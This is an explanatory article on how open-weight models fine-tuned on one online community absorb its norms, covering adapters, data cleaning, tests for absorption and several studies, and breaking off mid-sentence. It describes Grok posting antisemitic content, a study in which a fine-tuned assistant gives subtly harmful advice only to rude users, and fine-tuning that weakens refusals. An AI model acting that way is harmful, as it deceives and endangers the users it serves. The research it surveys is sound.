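# Norm absorption when open-weight language models are fine-tuned on a single online community

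## Open-weight models and how amateurs fine-tune them on community text

An open-weight model is a language model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Their publishers pay for the first and by far the largest round of training, and everyone else can start from the resulting model. *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi AI university MBZUAI, points out that there is little need to build a model from scratch when a capable one can be adapted. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of text.

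Some people fine-tune a model on a community corpus, which is the text of a single forum, chat server or fandom. The resulting model tends to write like the community's members, and it may also pick up their values and the way they treat one another. Norm absorption is a lasting shift of this kind that appears without anyone asking the model for it.

A person with a gaming computer and a copy of a forum's archive can now fine-tune an open-weight model on it without the forum or the model's publisher knowing. The best-known such model is GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on posts from 4chan's politics board in 2022 and then used to post there.

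### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It calculates these probabilities using numbers called parameters, or weights, and a mid-sized model has billions of them.

A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a forum question, it may produce an answer, another question or a signature line, since all of these follow questions on web pages. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on requests and suitable responses, so it answers as an assistant and declines some requests. Its input also follows a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. The software company Red Hat advises keeping this template when training such a model further, so that the format stays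 consistent.

Publishers often release both kinds, and an amateur can fine-tune either.

### What fine-tuning lowers

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For each token in the training text, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to that token, takes the logarithm and changes its sign. The loss is the sum:

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_t$ is the next token and $y_{<t}$ is all the text before it. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual for a widely used training tool, gives the loss in this form. The first round of training lowers the same loss over far more text.

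In an invented forum for people who restore old bicycles, one post reads "clean it and grease it". Before fine-tuning, the model gives "grease" a probability of 0.02, which adds 3.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.2, the token adds only 1.6. The program calculates which direction of change in each trainable parameter would lower $L$, moves each one slightly in its own direction, and goes on to the next few examples.

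Suppose that at some point in such conversations seven posts in ten go on to recommend grease and three recommend a new part. A model that gives grease a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 there. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.76. The loss is lowest when the probability matches the frequency in the corpus, so training moves the model toward producing each recommendation as often as the members did. $L$ has no term for whether a post is true or civil, so a wrong answer that appears as often as the right one counts just as much.

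### Adapters

Full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, takes far more memory than running the model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) report in *QLoRA* that it takes more than 780 GB for a model with 65 billion parameters, which is more than hobbyists' machines have. That is about twelve bytes per parameter, consistent with two for the weight, two for the gradient used to update it, and eight for two running averages that the usual training method keeps.

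Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way to leave nearly all of those parameters alone. A model's weights sit in large matrices. For a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, their method keeps $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

The rank, $r$, is small. If $W$ measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 16 have 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so the altered model is identical to the original until training changes it. The adapter consists of these pairs of thin matrices across the model's layers. The method is based on the assumption that changing a model's task or manner requires changing $W$ along only a few directions.

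In one case, members of IrregularChat, an online community interested in cybersecurity and drones, trained an assistant on their own material, starting from the instruction-tuned Gemma 4. They trained 267 million parameters out of 31.5 billion, or 0.85%.

Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed to train OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Almost all of the remaining memory held the fixed weights, at two bytes each. Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory for fixed weights by storing each one in four bits, which allows sixteen possible values. They spaced these values according to the bell curve that trained weights tend to follow, and gave each small block of weights its own scale so that an extreme value could not distort the weights in other blocks. The program converts the weights back to sixteen bits to multiply with them. With this method, the 65-billion-parameter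 model fitted in under 48 GB. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed weights took about 5 GB and the adapter 26 MB.

Slow Data's *LLMs are a strong baseline for shitposting* describes using this method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on friends' chat messages, on a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory. At sixteen bits, the weights alone would have taken up 6 GB.

The shortcut lowers measured performance only slightly. Islam (2026), in *AQLoRA*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions and got 88.8% right with four-bit weights and 89.0% with sixteen-bit weights. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. A few thousand chosen chat messages are well within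 that limit, but the whole archive of a large forum may not be. Models with equal scores can also differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the altered matrices and found that the changes made by the two methods differ greatly in structure. Researchers who observe a side effect in fully fine-tuned models therefore need to check for it separately in models with adapters.

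### What it costs in 2026

Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, publishes the least graphics memory that training an adapter takes:

| Parameters in the model | Fixed weights in 4 bits | Fixed weights in 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 3.5 GB | 8 GB |
| 8 billion | 6 GB | 22 GB |
| 14 billion | 8.5 GB | 33 GB |
| 32 billion | 26 GB | 76 GB |
| 70 billion | 41 GB | 164 GB |

These figures are minimums. Islam measured a peak of 10.0 GiB (a unit about 7% larger than the GB) for a 7-billion-parameter model that Unsloth lists at 5 GB, probably because Islam's runs handled six examples at a time. A 14-billion-parameter model peaked at 12.4 GiB, which still fits easily on a 24 GB consumer card. Saving memory slows training, which ran 17% to 42% faster with sixteen-bit weights where they fitted on the card.

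IrregularChat fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter model on two data-centre cards with 192 GB of memory each, and the first run took 94 minutes. According to Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide*, the same model can be trained in 22 GB with four-bit weights, and a point-and-click program can run the training. Unsloth also offers ready-made notebooks on free hosted hardware for models under 22 billion parameters.

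A model that fits on a graphics card won't necessarily produce good results. The 3-billion-parameter model on the laptop picked up some rhythm and vocabulary but often lost the thread of the conversation. Slow Data succeeded with an 8-billion-parameter model on a rented card, for about $30. Tens of dollars and a weekend is a fairer estimate of what a good model requires than the 4 GB laptop example.

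The dataset can also be small enough for an active forum to produce in days. NVIDIA suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for adapters, and Unsloth's *Datasets Guide* gives a minimum of 100 and recommends more than 1,000.

### From a thread to training examples

On the invented bicycle forum, a newcomer named Marrow asks whether to replace a bottom bracket, the bearing that the pedals turn on, because it squeaks on hills. Tess, a regular, replies that nobody on the forum buys a bracket before trying grease, and fourteen members give the reply a thumbs-up. Odile writes that bearings wear out and that fitting a new one takes twenty minutes, and gets one thumbs-up. Somebody posts a link to a video without comment. A moderator moves the thread and leaves a notice. Marrow later reports that the squeak is gone and endorses grease.

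A program can easily copy the thread, with names, times and reactions, along with thousands of others. Cleaning the archive then determines which posts the model can imitate, so two people can start with the same archive and train on quite different versions of the community. Hardly anyone would keep the bare link or the moderator's notice, but Odile's reply is a harder case. Slow Data kept only messages that had drawn enough reactions from the group, about 10,000 out of a million. A rule like that would keep Tess's reply and remove Odile's, so the training data would show agreement on a forum that argued about grease. The filter selects what members reward, which can differ a good deal from what they usually write. Slow Data suspected that it also removed dry humour and references that only one or two people understood. Other filters skew the data in other ways. In *Fine-tuning an abomination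 based on myself*, taskylizard (2025) removed messages by keyword and by age.

The next step is to split the thread into pairs of post and reply. Marrow's question is paired with Tess's answer, and also with Odile's if it is still there. Tess's answer could also be paired with Marrow's closing report, which replies to it. For a longer thread, someone has to decide how much of the earlier conversation to include before each reply. A joke that refers to something three messages earlier makes no sense without those messages, so Slow Data included the last few messages before each reply.

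The examples then need a format. Plain continuation keeps the thread as one running text and trains the model to write all of it, including Marrow's question. Unsloth classes this as continued pretraining because it resembles how the publisher trained the base model. The alternative formats the thread as a conversation, with the question as the user's message and the reply as the assistant's. A forum thread has many speakers and this format has two roles, so somebody must decide who plays the assistant, which also affects whose voice and attitudes the model adopts. Using Tess's reply trains the model to write as a regular, while using Marrow's closing report trains it to write as a grateful newcomer. taskylizard used only one person's own messages, and the resulting model imitated that person rather than a server.

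Whatever roles the messages have, the training program can compute the loss over the whole conversation or only over the replies. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting that limits the loss to the replies, leaving out the user's messages and any standing instructions. With that setting, the model still reads Marrow's question but is not trained to write it. The first training run at IrregularChat computed the loss over the whole conversation, including a standing instruction that was identical in all 3,970 training examples. The team later concluded that most of the training signal had gone into memorising that instruction.

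Training consists of repeated passes over the examples, and the model copies them more closely as the number of passes grows. After one or two passes it may have learned that this forum prefers grease, while after many it may repeat Tess's sentence word for word in reply to a question about brakes. IrregularChat compared a run of five passes with one of eight on the same 10,435 examples. The share of tokens that the model predicted correctly rose from 59% to 92% in the training text but fell from 68.5% to 64% in text held back from training. The team also changed the strength of the adapter and added random noise during training, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the extra passes.

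Sampling is the last step. Someone types a new question, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Most programs have a temperature setting that raises or lowers the probability of the likeliest tokens before each draw. If grease has a probability of 0.7 and a new part 0.3, a temperature of 1 leaves both unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them, which raises grease to about 0.84. Odile's side of the argument, which makes up 30% of the forum's posts, then appears only about 15% of the time.

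## What it means for a model to absorb a community's norms

A community norm is a pattern of conduct that members of a community commonly follow, approve of or enforce. On the invented bicycle forum, one norm is to try grease before buying a part. This definition covers both descriptive norms (what members do) and injunctive norms (what they approve of or punish), which social psychologists treat separately. Trying grease is a norm of both kinds, since most members recommend it and give a thumbs-up to others who do. The two kinds can also conflict, as when a forum's members answer beginners sarcastically most of the time but still thank the few who answer patiently.

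Fine-tuning teaches descriptive norms directly because it shifts a model's output toward the frequencies in the text. The model can learn injunctive norms only where approval or punishment has left a trace in the text, such as a scolding reply, a word of thanks or a gap where a moderator deleted something.

### Site-wide, shared and local norms

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, used those gaps to map the norms of Reddit, a site made up of topic-based forums called subreddits. They recorded comments as people posted them between May 2016 and March 2017, and checked each one again a day later. When a moderator removes a comment, Reddit replaces its text with a placeholder, but the researchers' earlier copy still had the original. After cleaning the data, they had 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits.

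A removed comment shows what one subreddit's moderators wouldn't allow. To estimate whether other subreddits' moderators would also have removed it, Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each subreddit to tell removed comments from those that stayed up. They ran all 100 classifiers on every removed comment, grouped the subreddits whose classifiers agreed, and sorted the comments each group would remove into topics. Three people then read examples from each topic and named the norm the comments broke.

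They found eight norms that hold across most of the site, which they call macro norms. Comments that broke these norms included personal attacks, racist and homophobic abuse, and criticism of moderators, and at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted their removal. Another 21 norms hold within groups of subreddits. One group of heavily moderated forums, including those for science and history, removes jokes, and some groups remove comments that only say thank you. Hostility toward Muslims and immigrants broke a norm in just one group of three subreddits. The remaining 15 norms are local to single subreddits. Moderators of r/askscience, for instance, remove explanations based on high-school science.

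These counts are rough, because the classifiers reached an average F1 score of only 71.4% on evenly balanced data (F1 accounts for both missed removals and false alarms), and the three readers could not name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics. The levels still matter for fine-tuning, because an archive of one subreddit contains norms from all of them. A model trained on r/askscience that starts to argue the way people do all over Reddit has learned a real norm, but it could have learned it from almost any subreddit.

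A community's posted rules leave out many of its norms. In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 subreddits, but moderators also enforce unwritten norms. On r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum, they removed comments that cited Wikipedia as evidence, although no written rule forbade it.

### What a corpus shows and hides

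Moderation changes how often a model sees each kind of comment in training. If moderators delete every bare thank-you, the archive contains hardly any, and a model trained on it will rarely reply with one. Enforcement has turned an injunctive norm into a descriptive one, and the model can learn to follow the norm without seeing a reason for it. This depends on whether the forum was copied before or after moderators deleted the comments. An archive recorded live, as in Chandrasekharan and colleagues' study, still contains comments that moderators later took down.

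Moderators also remove only a small share of the comments that break norms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 broke norms such as those against personal attacks and bigotry, and that moderators removed one in twenty of those violations. About 6% of the remaining comments were therefore still violations. For 2020 and 2021 the estimates are 4.28% and one in ten, which leaves almost 4%. If a model is trained on such an archive, its training data includes personal attacks, the most common violation, at nearly the rate people wrote them. Moderators were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove misogyny, vulgarity and inflammatory political comments, so the archive makes a community look more tolerant of some violations than of others.

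Votes record approval, so a filter based on reactions, like Slow Data's, favours injunctive norms over descriptive ones. But a vote total can hide disagreement. Lin and Wei (2026) point out in *CommunityBench* that Reddit publishes only the difference between upvotes and downvotes. A comment with ten upvotes and five downvotes therefore gets the same score as one with 100 upvotes and 95 downvotes, although only the first has clear support.

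### Three tests for norm absorption

Plenty of fine-tuned models sound like a forum. A model has absorbed one of the forum's norms when the corresponding conduct passes three tests:

- It appears without a request. The prompt doesn't name the community, ask for its style or invite the behaviour.
- It extends to matters that the corpus never discussed.
- It lies in the weights. It persists in a fresh conversation with no instructions and no earlier posts to copy, and it goes away when someone runs the same prompt on the original weights.

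Since a program draws each reply at random, one reply can't settle the matter. The tests call for a comparison of rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{conduct} \mid x, W') - P(\text{conduct} \mid x, W)$$

Here $W$ is the original weights, $W'$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $x$ is a prompt that makes no request and lies outside the corpus. Suppose somebody asks the original model and the bicycle model 100 questions about noisy laptops, old printers and dripping taps, which the forum never discussed. The original model recommends cleaning the item before replacing it in 30 replies, and the bicycle model does so in 70. $\Delta$ is then 0.4, and the bicycle model has applied the forum's thrift to things other than bicycles.

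The tests exclude topic knowledge, memorisation and role-play, which people easily mistake for norms. Knowing the sizes of bottom brackets is topic knowledge, and it has no bearing on a question about a printer. A model that repeats Tess's sentence about grease word for word has memorised a post, which a tester can discover by searching the corpus for the reply. Role-play is excluded because the original model can probably imitate a gruff bicycle mechanic if asked, but it stops when the instruction is removed.

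Vocabulary is harder to classify. A model that picks up a forum's slang may use it everywhere without being asked, which passes all three tests. Slang is a norm only where members treat it as a matter of conduct, for example by correcting outsiders who use the wrong word. In other cases, a tester can rewrite both models' replies in neutral English and compare the recommendations and judgements. If these are the same, only the wording changed.

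Some developers name the community in an instruction that stays in place throughout training, and the model may then behave like a member only when that instruction is present. Although training has changed the model's weights, this does not count as absorption unless the behavior also appears without the instruction.

### Grok in July 2025

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed a July 7 update that restored some outdated lines to Grok's instructions and stayed live for 16 hours. One line told Grok to "understand the tone, context and language of the post" and reflect them in its response. Others told it to reply like a human and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI ran experiments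 to isolate the lines responsible and concluded that they had made Grok prioritize following the earlier posts in a thread, including any hate speech, over its core values.

On this account, Grok did not absorb any norms, because it was following instructions to copy the tone of whatever thread it was in, which is similar to role-play.

Other evidence complicates the account. Engadget reports that Grok made some of its Nazi references without any prompting from users. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post in which Musk described spending hours on the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and complained that "there is too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George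 Washington University, said that developers initially train such models on unfiltered online text and that the changed instructions appeared to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic content.

Both explanations can be true. Any model trained on the open web can write an extremist post, and an instruction can make it much more likely to do so. A test of whether a norm is in the weights therefore has to look for a changed tendency under a neutral prompt, rather than the mere ability to write such posts. If Musk was right and Grok's weights did lean toward such posts, that tendency came from the web at large, so the episode would still not be a case of a model absorbing one community's norms.

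### Hard cases

In some chat communities, friends greet each other with insults. *On the definition of toxicity in NLP* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2023) defines toxicity as causing stress by going against accepted morality and norms of interaction in a given context, so a word can be abusive in one group and harmless in another. By that definition, a greeting that every member takes as friendly isn't toxic. If a model fine-tuned on such a community opens a conversation about tax forms by insulting a stranger, it passes all three tests and has absorbed the habit of greeting people with insults. But it hasn't learned that members insult people they know, which is what makes the habit friendly. A chat log contains many of these insults but very little information about who knows whom. A toxicity score would detect the hostility toward the stranger, but it couldn't show whether the model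 had learned the norm correctly.

A fandom's rule against spoilers is hard to test for in a different way, because following it means leaving something out. Chandrasekharan and colleagues use spoilers to illustrate what they call passive norms, which members observe so reliably that moderators never need to enforce them. Their classifiers can't detect such norms because there are no removed comments to learn from. A fine-tuned model that leaves out an ending may simply not know it. A tester would first check that the model knows how a series unrelated to the fandom ends, then ask for a summary of that series and see whether the model warns the reader or withholds the ending more often than the original model does.

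Cleaning the data can even reverse this norm. Fans often post spoilers behind a tag that hides the text until a reader clicks on it. If a program strips out the formatting, it removes the tag but leaves the spoiler, so the training data shows fans giving away endings to anyone who asks.

On a harm-reduction forum, people who use drugs advise each other on how to lower the risks. Members answer questions plainly and dislike moralising. A model fine-tuned there may start answering questions that the original instruction-tuned model declined. It could have absorbed the forum's attitude, or training could simply have weakened its refusals. Its answers about drugs would look the same in either case, but its answers on other subjects would differ. If it had absorbed the attitude, it would give someone planning a long fast or a solo climb practical precautions without lecturing them. Weakened refusals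 would also lead it to help somebody commit fraud, which nothing on the forum encourages.

The last case comes from careless data cleaning. Many subreddits use a bot called AutoModerator, which removes posts and leaves a notice explaining why. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 101,502 of its comments among the 4.6 million they first collected, and discarded them all. If an amateur leaves such notices in the training data, the model may reproduce them as memorised boilerplate, even in a private chat where no message has been removed. If the model instead generated newly worded replies, on any subject, saying that users' questions were too vague or belonged elsewhere, it would have absorbed a norm, but one that moderators follow and ordinary members don't. A claim of absorption therefore needs to specify whose conduct the model learned.

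### Opinions learned from partisan tweets

In *CommunityLM*, an early attempt to find a community's opinions in a fine-tuned model, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained two copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 4.7 million tweets each. One copy was trained on tweets from users who followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republicans, and the other on tweets from users who followed at least two Republicans and no Democrats. Each model then generated 1,000 completions for each of a set of prompts that began with the name of a person or group, such as "Joe Biden is the". A classifier scored each completion as positive, neutral or negative.

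Jiang and colleagues checked the averages against a survey in which 3,080 Americans had rated the same 30 people and groups. The task was to predict which party's supporters rated each one more warmly. The best version of the method averaged 97.33% correct over five runs, or about 29 of the 30. GPT-2 without fine-tuning got at most 77.33%, even when the sentence opened with a phrase such as "As a Democrat, I think".

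The prompts named no party, and the difference between the two models came from their weights. That satisfies two of the tests. The study is weak on the test of new matters, because between 65% and 70% of the checked completions appeared in the training tweets, so the models were mostly repeating things that users had written. Training for ten passes over the data probably contributed, and Jiang and colleagues advise using fewer to reduce repetition. The fine-tuned models had the communities' opinions, but a program that searched the tweets for each surname and averaged the sentiment got 28 of the 30 right without a language model. GPT-3 Curie, a larger model that Jiang and colleagues prompted but did not fine-tune, also got 28.

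### Stance without knowledge of the event

Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025), in *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, tried to rule out recall by removing it. They studied how Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers on Telegram, and American conservatives and liberals on X, respond to uncertain reports. For example, when evidence emerged in April 2022 that Russian troops had killed civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, many Russian bloggers called it staged or cited official denials, while Ukrainian bloggers described the physical evidence or condemned the killers as evil. Gerard and colleagues sorted the posts about each event into categories like these to get a distribution of responses for each community.

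Gerard and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters on posts from before each event. The original training data had probably included text about the events, so they next set out to delete that knowledge. They averaged a model's internal activity over 100 texts about Bucha and subtracted the average for 100 texts about related events. They then looked at the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, found those whose output most resembled the difference, and reduced that output almost to zero.

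The deletion worked well on their checks. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about Bucha fell from 92.3% to 1.3%, while accuracy on unrelated facts stayed at 98%. When asked what had happened in Bucha, one model described a castle in Austria. Indirect questions meant to elicit the town's name did so 4.8% of the time, down from 91.8%.

The models then responded to anonymised reports, such as one about alleged crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed Ukrainian town. A classifier put their responses into the same categories as the posts, and Gerard and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

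$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\frac12\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k},\qquad M_k=\frac{P_k+Q_k}{2}$$

$P_k$ is the share of the community's posts in category $k$, and $Q_k$ is the share of the model's responses in that category. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. The models have lost their knowledge of the event in every column of the table below.

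| Event and community | Fine-tuned | Prompt only | Adapted to the opposing community | Not adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucha, Russian | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Bucha, Ukrainian | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Mariupol theatre bombing, Russian | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Mariupol theatre bombing, Ukrainian | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Harris–Trump debate, conservative | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
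| Harris–Trump debate, liberal | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

Even without knowledge of the events, the fine-tuned models came much closer to their communities than the unadapted ones did. Adapted models that kept this knowledge scored 0.05 to 0.09, so deleting it made little difference. Size mattered only slightly. On the Russian posts about Bucha, a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.13 and one with 8 billion scored 0.09. These results are the best evidence so far that fine-tuning on a community transfers its way of judging new reports as well as its opinions about old ones.

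The match is looser than the low divergence makes it appear. If a community split 90 to 10 between two categories and a model split 55 to 45, the divergence would be 0.12, about the same as for the fine-tuned models. The Russian posts about Bucha had only three categories, one of which was for posts that didn't fit the other two. The events were new to the models, but the training posts came from the same bloggers writing about the same war. Nobody has checked whether a model trained on these posts would also suspect a staged provocation behind a food recall. Gerard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee complete deletion and that their events may not represent other fields.

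The models in the "prompt only" column had no fine-tuning, just a sentence such as "You are a Russian military blogger analyzing events from a pro-Russian perspective", and they did almost as well as the fine-tuned models. The original models evidently already had enough information to imitate such bloggers. Fine-tuning added the tendency to respond that way without the instruction, which is the change the definition requires. The study's evidence for absorption is the gap between the fine-tuned and unadapted models, which ranges from 0.25 to 0.41. The much smaller gap between fine-tuning and prompting suggests that training on a corpus may often select a stance the model could already take, at least for communities as widely discussed as these.

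### Recognising a community and knowing what it likes

Less famous communities are harder to imitate from a description. Lin and Wei's benchmark uses 12,149 Reddit discussions from 6,919 subreddits. For each discussion, a model reads a profile of the community and about four real replies, then tries to pick the one members preferred, as measured by votes. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with about a quarter for guessing. Accuracy was lower still for small subreddits. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

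The same models were much better at identifying which subreddit a discussion came from, and GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. The questions included the votes on each reply, so correct answers might have come from recognising what different communities like. But when Lin and Wei removed the votes, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, which shows that it had been recognising communities mainly by their subject matter. Fine-tuning could similarly produce a model that reliably sounds as if it belongs on a particular forum but is poor at predicting what its members approve of.

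The benchmark also shows a weakness in the divergence measure that Gerard and colleagues relied on. When Lin and Wei asked models to predict the whole distribution of votes, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence, 0.113, yet it identified the most popular reply less than 10% of the time. It probably spread its predictions almost evenly, which keeps divergence low when members' votes are also spread out. A low divergence is more convincing when the model also ranks the replies correctly.

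These tests put the community in the prompt, so they measure what a model can infer, not what it has absorbed. In a further experiment, Lin and Wei fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on their data about community preferences. It predicted individuals' answers to social surveys better than a model given demographic details in its prompt. What the model learned from Reddit votes carried over to survey questions, but the training data came from many communities, so the experiment can't show what any single one contributed.

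### What counts as the community

Each of these studies had to define a community. Jiang and colleagues did so by whom people follow, and Lin and Wei by subreddit. Ghaffari, Goodarzi and colleagues (2026), in *RedditPersona*, tested how much this choice matters. They collected 16 million comments from 112 subreddits about life in cities and grouped the same 301,429 users in five different ways. For each grouping, they trained an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model on the ten largest groups. They had each adapter write replies for those groups and tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the wording which group a reply was for. Random guessing would score about 0.1.

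| How users were grouped | Identifiability of the group | Similarity to real text |
|---|---|---|
| By subreddit | 0.262 | 0.079 |
| By which subreddits they share | 0.239 | 0.105 |
| By shared subreddits and similar writing | 0.224 | 0.157 |
| By who replies to whom | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| By similar writing | 0.132 | 0.205 |

Identifiability fell by half from the top of the table to the bottom, even though every division drew on the same users. It was higher when the groups matched subreddit boundaries more closely. Ghaffari and colleagues also measured similarity to real text with MAUVE, a standard score, and found that it rose as identifiability fell. A researcher could therefore report a strong or weak community voice from the same archive, depending on how they grouped the users.

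Neither column measures norms. The classifier uses word frequencies, so it could tell a cycling group from a housing group by their nouns. Ghaffari and colleagues also named the group in the system prompt during training, which makes it impossible to separate how the model behaves by default from how it behaves when the prompt names the group.

In the study, fine-tuning brought the mix of positive and negative sentiment in the replies much closer to that of real comments. The divergence dropped from 0.302 for the original model to between 0.067 and 0.113 for the five adapters. But an adapter trained on all the groups pooled together reached 0.090, so most of the change in sentiment came from training on Reddit comments of any kind. $\Delta$ compares a fine-tuned model only with its original, so it would include this whole change in the measured effect of whichever community supplied the text.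 To isolate one community's share, a tester also needs a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of text from other forums.

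## Whose persona the fine-tuned model adopts

A persona is the consistent character, voice and attitudes that a model displays. A community corpus contains many speakers, but fine-tuning a model on it produces a single speaker whose identity isn't obvious.

A model fine-tuned on the invented bicycle forum could speak as a composite member, who recommends grease in one conversation and a new bearing in the next and matches no actual member. It could speak as one identifiable person, such as Tess, with her opinions and turns of phrase. Or it could remain an assistant that describes itself as an AI and does what users ask, but has picked up the regulars' thrift and their bluntness toward beginners. A tester who finds the model blunt needs to know which speaker it imitates before calling bluntness a forum norm, because the model may be copying a trait that only Tess has.

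### How the training format affects the speaker

Ghaffari and colleagues trained a model to imitate a composite member. In each training example, the user message contained a post, up to three comments and the comment that a member was answering, and the assistant message was that member's real reply. The replies came from many members, and the system prompt named their group but not the individual, so the loss is lowest for a model that divides its probability among all of them. *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse* (2025) uses similar pairs of Reddit comments and replies to make Llama 2 imitate polarised commenters.

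A trainer can make a model imitate one person by training it only on that person's messages, as taskylizard did. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes a way to imitate individual users with a model trained on thousands of people. The training data keeps each user's comments together, and before each reply the model is given between 3 and 29 of that user's earlier exchanges as chat turns, so it learns to continue as whoever wrote them. The model takes the user's identity from the conversation and doesn't retain it afterward, so it hasn't absorbed any one user's habits in the sense of the third test, which requires a fresh conversation.

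The training data can also keep the assistant's role explicit. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), the system prompt describes an assistant that helps people write in a casual social-media style, the user asks for a tweet on some topic, and the reply is a real person's tweet. The casual voice therefore belongs to the requested tweet rather than to the assistant.

An assistant that keeps its role can still take on traits from people in the training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 model-written stories about people, each formatted as the assistant's answer to a story request. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character starts giving subtly harmful advice just after being insulted. The fine-tuned assistant then did the same in ordinary chats on topics the stories didn't cover. It gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user was rude and in none where the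 user stayed polite. A copy trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

The researchers also tested which characters influence the model most. They trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about a helpful character and 4,000 about a dismissive one. One character starts talking about bees when told not to do something, and the other starts talking about crows. The assistant later picked up the helpful character's habit in about 50% of tests and the dismissive character's in about 10%, averaged over runs with the two habits swapped. With a character who gives help and an equally polite one who asks for it, the gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20%. When a system prompt told the model to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit appeared more often than the helpful character's. The model had learned both habits, and the persona in use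 determined which one appeared.

These results suggest that an assistant trained to write out whole threads from the bicycle forum will pick up more traits from Tess and Odile, who give advice, than from Marrow, who asks for it. The effect may be weaker with real threads, since each story was written to display one trait clearly and forum members show their traits less clearly.

### Characters learned in pretraining

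The leading explanation starts with pretraining, the first and largest round of training. Web text comes from many kinds of people, and a model can predict it better by inferring what kind of person is writing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic call their version of this idea the persona selection model. According to the summary in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and later training brings out one of them, the assistant. On this account, fine-tuning on a forum makes the model more likely to play certain characters it could already simulate.

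A simplified version treats the model's output as a weighted average over characters:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, p_k(y \mid x)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that character $k$ would write reply $y$ to text $x$, and $w_k$ is that character's weight. Suppose the assistant has a weight of 0.99 and a gruff mechanic has 0.01, and every reply on the forum is ten times as probable from the mechanic. After two such replies, the weights are about equal. After three, the mechanic's weight is 0.91. Replies in a prompt can have this effect for one conversation, and fine-tuning makes it last. The mechanic's other habits, such as impatience with questions about tax forms, also become more probable, even though the forum never discussed tax.

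Real models contain no such list of characters, and training doesn't calculate weights this way. The results in *Story Imprinting* are also hard to explain as a simple change of character, because the assistant adopted individual traits from human characters while still identifying as an AI.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which let researchers look for these shifts inside a model. Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. To find the vector for rudeness, a researcher asks the model the same questions under two instructions, one that calls for rude replies and one that calls for polite ones. A judge model discards replies that make no sense or don't show the trait. The researcher averages the activations over all the tokens of each remaining reply, then over all the replies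 of each kind, and subtracts:

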